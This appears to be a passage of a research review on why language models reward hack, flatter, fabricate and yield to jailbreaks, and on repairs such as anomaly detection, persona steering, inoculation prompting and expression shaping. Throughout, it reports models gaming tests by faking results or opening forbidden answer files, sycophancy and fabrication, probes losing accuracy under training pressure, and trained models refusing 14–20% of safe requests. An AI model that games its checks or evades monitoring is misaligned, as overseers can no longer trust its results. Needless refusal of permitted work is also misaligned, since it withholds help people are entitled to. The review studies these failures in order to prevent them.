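A shared cause could also lie in training. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, treat sycophancy, fabricated reasoning and cheating on tests as forms of reward hacking. For a prompt x and a response y, they define the proxy gap as

Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y),

where r* is the true reward and r̃ is the proxy. They explain the failures by what they call the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, which has three parts. First, people care about many things at once, such as truth, tone and safety, and a reward compresses them into one number, so very different responses can get the same score. A valid proof and a made-up argument might both earn full marks. Second, training searches hard for high scores and finds the responses where the proxy is wrong. Third, developers often update the evaluator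 along with the model, which can leave both with the same blind spots.

Reward hacking fits this account by definition. In the group of eight coding attempts, the reward did not distinguish between an honest solution and two faked test results. Sycophancy fits well too, at least where raters favor agreement, as the GPT-4o update suggests.

The account explains fabrication in base models less well. Wang and colleagues mostly discuss models that justify an answer with reasoning they didn't use, which a reward for plausible explanations could encourage. But a base model invents facts before anyone has trained it on a reward. Reward hacking also requires a proxy to improve while the real goal suffers. The text-prediction loss might count as a proxy for truth, since developers want true answers and the loss measures only how well the model predicts text, but prediction and truthfulness usually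 improve together in pretraining.

For example, suppose a base model knows nothing about someone's birthday and spreads its probability over 365 dates. Its average loss is ln 365, or 5.9. If it learns from other texts that the person was born between June and August, it can spread the probability over 92 dates, and the loss falls to ln 92, or 4.5. The chance of naming the right date rises from 1 in 365 to 1 in 92. The model still fabricates most of the time, but because it lacks information and rarely sees "I don't know" in such texts. It has not found a way to get a low loss without the truth. (Repeated misconceptions are an exception, because there the model lowers its loss by copying something false.)

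Jailbreaks are a different kind of problem, because no one rewards the model when an attacker rewrites a request, and the attacker does the searching. The proxy gap can still matter earlier, in safety training, as Qi and colleagues' finding about opening refusals shows. But suppose a developer's grader scores every response perfectly, and the training set contains no harmful requests hidden in code. The proxy gap is zero on every training example, yet the model may still answer a hidden request. The fault is that training didn't cover the case, rather than that it rewarded the wrong thing. An attack that supplies the opening of the reply doesn't need a gap in safety training, since it works on base models that have had no safety training.

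Wang and colleagues blur this difference when they list "goal misgeneralization" as a near-synonym of reward hacking. Goal misgeneralization usually means that a model trained with a correct reward pursues the wrong goal in new situations.

A useful test of the proxy account is whether a failure gets worse when developers optimize the training signal harder.

| Failure | Training signal | Effect of optimizing it harder |
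|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Test results and other scores | Worse when cheating pays and honest success is rare |
| Sycophancy | Human ratings and preference models | Often worse, depending on the raters and the task |
| Fabrication in assistants | Right-or-wrong grading | Probably worse, though few experiments isolate the grading |
| Fabrication in base models | Text prediction | Usually better |
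| Jailbreaks | Safety examples and ratings | Usually better for the kinds of attack that training covers |

The account could cover the last two rows if any difference between what a model is trained to do and what people want counted as a proxy gap. But it would then mean only that people judge the model by an outside standard. It would fit every failure a trained model could have and would no longer predict which failures grow with more training.

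Even where the account fits best, its strongest claims go too far. Wang and colleagues call the decline in quality under heavy optimization a "structural guarantee", but Skalse and colleagues, whose definition they use, warned that a hackable reward by no means guarantees hacking. Wang and colleagues also say the conflict between sycophancy and accuracy gets worse in smarter models. But capability can't be the main explanation, because recent models vary too much in how often they agree inappropriately and how often they cheat.

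### Bias, variance and incoherence

An answer that is wrong in the same way every time looks like something the model learned, while mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next look more like malfunctions. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's error is of each kind, to learn whether advanced AI will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being "a hot mess" that pursues no goal.

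Their method runs one fixed model many times on the same question. Write each answer as a list f with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and write the correct answer y in the same way. If f̄ is the model's average answer, then

average of ‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̄‖² + average of ‖f̄ − f‖².

The left side is the error. The first term on the right is the squared bias, which is how far the average answer is from the truth, and the second is the variance, which is how much the answers scatter around their average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

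incoherence = variance / error.

For a set of questions, the researchers add up the variances and the errors before dividing. Here are five imaginary models answering a four-option question where A is correct.

| The model's answers | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B 90% of the time, A 10% | 1.8 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| B, C and D equally often | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
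| All four equally often | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A 90% of the time, B 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The last model has the highest incoherence, although it only ever makes one mistake. If a model's only wrong answer is B, and it gives that answer with probability p, the squared bias is 2p² and the variance is 2p(1 − p). Incoherence is then 1 − p, which is simply the model's accuracy. A high value can therefore mean that errors are rare, even if they are always the same. (The main results use a version based on KL divergence, but the researchers found the same overall patterns with the version shown here.)

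#### Reasoning length, difficulty and model size

Hägele and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on science questions, general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In most tests they ran each question at least 30 times.

Incoherence rose in every setting as the model reasoned longer or took more actions. Difficulty could explain this, because models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were clearly more incoherent, although accuracy was about the same.

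As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the minimum of a function. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

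Averaging several answers reduces variance but does not change bias. For the hypothetical model that picks all four options equally often, averaging three answers would cut the variance from 0.75 to 0.25 and incoherence from 0.5 to 0.25. The researchers saw this pattern with o4-mini on science questions. They point out that an agent often can't average several attempts, because it can't undo its actions and start again.

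#### Criticism of the measure

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the paper's measure has little to do with what most people mean by incoherence. Under that measure, a model that almost never fails can score as highly incoherent, as the last row of the table shows, and a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent. RobertM also argued that in most of the experiments, errors became more consistent or stayed equally consistent as models grew, and that small networks in the optimizer experiment failed because they lacked ability, which is little evidence about the goals of a more capable system.

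One of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, defended the paper, replying that a model whose errors are mostly variance would still be safer because any unintended goal would differ from one run to the next. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship with model intelligence "inconsistent" and the link with long tasks their most robust finding.

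*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests another possible explanation for that link, which is that a long chain of reasoning can justify more of the answer options than a short one. Longer attempts would then end in more varied answers because of how the questions work, whatever the model. The correlation would still hold, but it would be weaker evidence that models lose track of a goal as they think.

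*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the paper's variance-based measure combines agents that lose track of early information, agents that never look for information they need, and agents that have everything they need and still choose badly. The essay suggests repeating the important information just before the agent decides, which should help only the first kind. No one has published results from this test, but they would be better evidence about a cause than the variance is.

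#### Why consistency does not decide between the views

The research on incoherence covers few of the cases where the default view is strongest. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts, how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the developer intended. Reward hacking belongs mainly to the second part, which they believe was negligible in their tasks. They expect that part to dominate in capable models whose developers specify the objective badly.

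Default behavior can produce inconsistent errors. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, as one would expect of a model trained to guess. If a model chose uniformly among all 365 dates, half of its error would be variance. A malfunction can also be consistent, since a part that wrongly suppresses "I don't know" for one familiar name may do so every time.

Consistency even depends on a setting outside the network. Developers can have a model pick its next word at random according to the probabilities, or always pick the most likely one. With the first setting, a model that slightly favors 15 June for an unknown birthday gives many different dates. With the second setting and the same prompt, it answers 15 June every time, and incoherence drops to zero. The weights and the training that made the model guess are the same in both cases.

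## Repairing a component versus changing the training

The two views make different predictions about which repairs will work. If a failure is an aberration, developers should be able to fix the faulty part without losing much else. A detector for the fault should also work on new topics and tasks, since the same part would be causing the failure there. If the failure is default behavior, it should come back by another route after a local edit, or the edit should weaken an ability that good outputs also depend on. A lasting repair would then need different data, rewards or scoring.

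An easy local repair isn't enough to establish whether a failure was an aberration or default behavior. If the trainers had cut the quiz network's familiar-name signal and kept training it with the same scoring rule, guessing would still have scored higher than "I don't know", and the network could have learned to guess again. It therefore matters whether a repair still works after further training and on unfamiliar prompts.

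### Detecting unusual reasons for an output

The prediction about detectors is the subject of a research program called mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to flag outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed it in 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault, some cameras, and an AI system that predicts what the cameras will show. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will stay there or whether someone will tamper with the cameras so that it only appears to stay. The predicted pictures could be identical in both cases. Christiano suggests starting from cases where the diamond appears on camera because it is there, and finding out how the model arrives at that prediction. The normal reason might be that the cameras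 catch light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same but this explanation no longer holds.

The method looks for inputs that the model handles oddly, even if the inputs look ordinary. Christiano sets aside that training rewarded accurate predictions and asks only how the weights produce them. This is a functional analysis in Cummins's sense, so the norm has to come from the person who picks the starting cases and vouches that nobody tampered with them. ARC also had no adequate definition of an "explanation" at the time, and thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for large models would be impossible.

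#### Models with two ways of answering

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried simpler detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt named Alice or one of 15 similar characters, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it named Bob or one of 15 others. The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer too.

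The main detectors learned only from easy questions with four of the Alice-type names. They then had to pick out the Bob-type prompts among hard questions with new names. One common detector measures how far an activation vector h lies from the trusted examples:

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

where μ is the average trusted activation and Σ describes how the trusted activations vary. With a single number instead of a vector, d is just the distance from the average in standard deviations.

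The table gives the average AUROC across detectors for each task, with the best result in parentheses.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Subtraction | 0.92 (1.00) | 0.90 (1.00) |
| Multiplication | 0.89 (1.00) | 0.92 (1.00) |
| Modular addition | 0.88 (1.00) | 0.89 (1.00) |
| Squaring | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
| City populations | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
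| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 (0.95) | 0.52 (0.58) |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 (0.96) | 0.53 (0.56) |
| Science questions | 0.52 (0.64) | 0.42 (0.57) |
| Sentiment | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

Detection worked well for arithmetic in both models, but Llama's average was close to chance on every other task. Three of those results are not very informative, because Llama never properly learned the second way of answering for hemispheres, implication or science questions. The detectors also failed on populations and sentiment, where Llama did learn it. The population data were also flawed, because the right answer was always "true" on the easy Alice questions and never on the hard ones, but the Mistral detectors worked despite this.

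Some of the successes are doubtful too. Mistral didn't learn the faulty rule for modular addition, yet the detectors separated the two kinds of prompt with an average AUROC of 0.88. They must have picked up something other than the rule, perhaps the type of name. Detection had been easier on most tasks when Johnston and colleagues used only the names Alice and Bob, which supports that suspicion.

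EleutherAI, where two of the three researchers worked, found that the results depended on how far apart the two kinds of prompt were in the model's activations. The two kinds were closer together in Llama than in Mistral, although Llama was generally better at the tasks. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop "practically important anomalous behaviour" that its methods would not reliably detect, and put the work on hold.

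These results are only weak evidence against the prediction that detectors carry over, because the researchers deliberately trained the quirks into the models. A detector can also do much better if it learns from examples of the failure, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu's monitor for reward hacking did.

#### When the failure is the usual case

The post *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* defines the task so that whatever a model does on the trusted inputs counts as "normal." If a failure is common among those inputs, the detector has no basis for flagging it.

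Suppose one reading of an agent's activations is around 0 in honest runs and around 1 in cheating runs, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each. If all the trusted runs are honest, a typical cheating run is 5 standard deviations from the average and easy to spot. If nine in ten trusted runs involve cheating, the average is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.36. A typical cheating run is then only 0.3 standard deviations away and a typical honest run is 2.5 away, so the detector would flag the honest runs.

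This could happen with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in most of Gray Swan's runs, or with the Bielik models that almost never decline a question. A developer could use only honest runs as trusted examples, but would have to judge which runs are honest. The detector would then flag departures from that standard, whether or not they were unusual for the model. The method is better suited to a failure like a role-play jailbreak, because the model usually refuses the same request without the role-play.

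### Steering during use and during training

Local repairs can harm a model's performance when the model applies them to every input. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method of steering Llama-3.3-70B toward honesty lowered its score on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, by 16 points. Ordinary text fell on the "dishonest" side of the method's boundary, so the method corrected text that needed no correction. The same method did little damage when steering toward compassion.

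In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed a way to use a direction during training instead. They used the term "persona vectors" for directions that represent traits such as sycophancy and hallucination. A developer can subtract a persona vector while the model writes. In preventative steering, the developer adds the vector while training the model on new data and stops adding it when training ends.

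Pushing a model toward a bad trait during training can help prevent it from learning that trait. Training raises the score of each word in the training text in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. If the model gives a flattering word a probability of 10%, this factor is 0.9. If the persona vector raises the probability to 95%, the factor is only 0.05. Because the vector already makes the flattery likely, training changes the weights less.

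Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserved MMLU scores. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked what else it changed. They trained three models on data full of sycophancy or fabrication, which raised scores for these traits from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows the trait scores that remained with preventative steering at full strength. The last column gives the success rate of harmful requests after training on the fabrication data, without and with steering.

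| Model | Sycophancy score | Fabrication score | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points as Tang and colleagues changed the steering strength, and the text stayed coherent. But much of each trait remained, especially fabrication. Steering during use looked more effective, with trait scores below 6% in every model, but it reduced the coherence of Llama's text to 40% in the fabrication test. The two methods aren't directly comparable, because the researchers applied steering during use to the original models, which had never been trained on the bad data.

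Training on fabrications had weakened refusals. More surprisingly, steering along the fabrication direction restored them far more than it reduced fabrication. That is hard to explain if the direction controls only fabrication, but it fits the suggestion that inventing an answer and complying with a harmful request both involve answering when the model could decline. This side effect was welcome, but those of sycophancy steering were mixed. In Qwen2.5-14B, it raised compliance with one set of unsafe requests from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller changes may be noise.

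### Asking for the bad behavior during training

Inoculation prompting achieves something similar with words. The trainer includes an instruction in the training examples, asking for the unwanted behavior, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Two groups published the method in October 2025.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learns both habits, but when every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered other questions in English, still often in capitals. The prompt's wording mattered in another experiment, where training on insecure code made models broadly misaligned. A prompt that described the code as insecure prevented most of the misalignment, but a similar prompt that left out the flaw didn't help.

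Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested reward hacking and sycophancy in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a base version of Qwen 2 on programs that all cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. When each training example included an instruction to write code that works only on that test, the model later wrote more correct programs and cheated less than after ordinary training. Two of the four instructions tested left the model better at the task than before training, presumably because it still learned to follow instructions and write valid code.

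One experiment on sycophancy used Gemma 2B, trained on math conversations in which the user was always right. Telling the model during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct, a technique called inoculation, made it less likely to endorse wrong solutions later. Changing "behave" to "respond" removed much of the benefit. Most of the prompts that worked also slightly reduced accuracy on the math task. In two of six models, inoculation made the model more likely to produce the unwanted behavior when asked for it.

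Anthropic has reported using the method for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026). *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) cites an Anthropic result in which the method reduced the broader misalignment that follows reward hacking by 75–90%. In reinforcement learning, it only partly protects against reward hacking itself, and the instruction can also lead the model to try more hacks.

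#### How the behavior comes back

Inoculation can leave the behavior in place under other prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on harmless data mixed with answers that fit Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler in 31% of responses to questions in the same format as the biographical ones. Of ten models trained with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven gave that name at most 1% of the time when the prompt was absent.

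The persona appeared in close to 100% of responses when the inoculation prompt was present, far more than without inoculation. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in a substantial share of responses, although it means the opposite of the inoculation prompt. A different inoculation prompt worked better, and only wording very similar to it brought the persona back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts are best at reviving a suppressed behavior when they produce activations close to those the inoculation prompt produces.

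In reinforcement learning a model trains on its own outputs, which may reduce the problem. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers it had written itself, the inoculation prompt produced misaligned responses 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the answers. Harmless and opposite prompts no longer produced any misaligned responses. But training on a model's own answers didn't help every model they tried.

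The default view predicts that local edits will not fully contain a bad behavior, and inoculation prompting, which changes the training, does not fully contain it either. This is probably because the training examples still teach the behavior, and the instruction only ties it to a context. Riché and colleagues therefore put the trait into a small set of extra weights, attached those weights during training and discarded them afterward. This produced fewer and weaker accidental triggers than inoculation prompts did. It also worked for traits that no prompt could bring out, such as writing in a cipher the model didn't know. Over nine tests it gave the best observed balance between suppressing bad traits and keeping good ones, though the uncertainty was too large to say by how much.

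### Putting an internal direction into the reward

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) treats all these methods as ways of "explaining away" an unwanted concept. It starts from the same formula as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, in which reward training multiplies a response's probability by e^(βr). If part of the reward, r_u, comes from flattery, flattering responses gain an extra factor of e^(βr_u). Steering and inoculation supply that factor temporarily, so the weights don't need to change to produce it. Filtering removes the examples that create it. A developer can also estimate r_u from the model's activations and subtract it from the reward.

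When Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as overconfidence in 5% of a model's training data, all four approaches generally reduced them. Filtering was less reliable for traits spread thinly through the text.

The company Goodfire tested the subtraction method on reward hacking in November 2026. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call the method expression shaping in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to combine given numbers into a target number. The prompt gave a range that contained the target, and the exact value was in a file that the model was instructed not to open. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 on the first attempt and slightly less on later ones, whether or not the model had opened the file.

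The researchers found a direction for forbidden actions and took its highest reading in each attempt. They converted the reading to s, the number of standard deviations above the average for a group of 32 attempts, and changed the reward to

r′ = r − λs,

with λ at most 0.4. Suppose eight attempts peek and succeed, eight succeed honestly and sixteen fail, and only the peeking attempts have a high reading. Without the penalty, both kinds of success earn 1 and the group average is 0.5, so training reinforces both. With λ = 0.4, a peeking attempt earns 0.31, an honest success 1.23 and a failure 0.23. The average is still 0.5, and training now makes peeking less likely.

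Ordinary training raised peeking from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. A penalty based on a random direction made no difference. With expression shaping, peeking almost vanished and the models solved 96–98% of the problems honestly. Discarding every attempt that peeked worked in only one of three runs.

The effect carried over to chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file, although the models had never trained on them. Models trained the ordinary way looked at the file in 99% of these puzzles. Models trained with expression shaping looked at it in at most 0.4% and solved 48–71% honestly, up from 26% before any training. The aberration view predicts this kind of transfer, but the researchers got it by changing the reward.

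The number task was unusually favorable because the target was always the lowest number in the range, so a model that noticed this could earn full marks without peeking. On coding problems that Phi could seldom solve honestly, about a quarter of its attempts were still hacks under Wu and Tang's shortcut penalty, which works on the same principle.

Training against a detector can also ruin the detector, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu found with their monitor. When Fel and colleagues let the model lower its penalty by changing the activations directly, the original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57%. It fell only to 87–90% when the probe's score was used just to adjust the reward. A newly fitted probe reached 97–98% in every case, so the information was still in the activations but had moved.

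#### Sycophancy that no single example shows

Penalizing individual responses failed in the same researchers' work on sycophancy. They trained the open model OLMo 3 on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which made it much more likely to give in when a user challenged a correct answer. Yet an AI judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the examples, and more often in rejected answers than in preferred ones. This probably happened because a large, more sycophantic model wrote the preferred answers, a small, less sycophantic model wrote the rejected ones, and OLMo learned the general difference between the two models.

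Filtering the data, subtracting a sycophancy score from the reward and inoculation prompting did no better than simply training less. Preventative steering had moderate success. The best method penalized the model's reliance on sycophancy. If m is the margin by which the model favors the preferred answer, h the activation vector and v the sycophancy direction, the penalty is the square of

(∇m·v)(h·v).

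The first factor is how much the margin would change if the activations moved along v, and the second is how far they already point that way. With this penalty, OLMo kept the gains in ability from training and became no more sycophantic than before. That result fits the default view well, since there were no bad examples to remove and the change had to be in what the model learned from all the training examples together.

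#### Harmful answers and fabrications

For harmful requests, Fel and colleagues used a harm direction as the only reward. Harmfulness scores fell from about 0.7 to 0.01 in two small models. Mistral 7B also resisted attacks that supplied the opening of its reply, scoring 0.04 instead of 0.81. But the models refused 14–20% of safe requests, and after much longer training they began moralizing or repeating refusals.

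The evidence on fabrication is less encouraging for training alone. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to find doubtful claims in text by Gemma-3-12B and had the model keep, retract or correct each one. Other probes scored the corrections, and those scores were part of the training reward. The complete system fabricated 58% less than the original model, and standard test scores held up. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model fabricating less by itself. The rest came from flagging and correcting claims while it wrote. Scoring that penalizes errors would more directly reduce the incentive to guess, but Kalai and colleagues have not trained a model with it.

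The table lists these results alongside those from local repairs of the same failures. The models and tests differ from row to row, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods.

| Failure | Local repair | Result and cost | Training change | Result and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Steering toward "unknown" | Few inventions; declines known names too | Probe scores as reward | 10% less alone, 58% with live corrections; test scores steady |
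| Sycophantic agreement | Ablating opinion heads | Most of it gone; cost unknown when the user is right | Reliance penalty | No increase; ability gains intact |
| Jailbreaks | Adding a refusal signal early in the reply | 74% refused; benign refusals up from 12% to 18% | Coupling harm and refusal signals | Llama: 43% down to 9%; code attacks mostly still work |
| Jailbreaks | | | Harm direction as reward | Harm score near zero; 14–20% of safe requests refused |
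| Reward hacking | Activation capping | 27% down to 3%; no clear loss; weaker outside code | Shortcut penalty | Phi: 99.9% down to 24.9%; slightly fewer problems solved |
| Reward hacking | | | Expression shaping | Peeking near zero; original probe less accurate |
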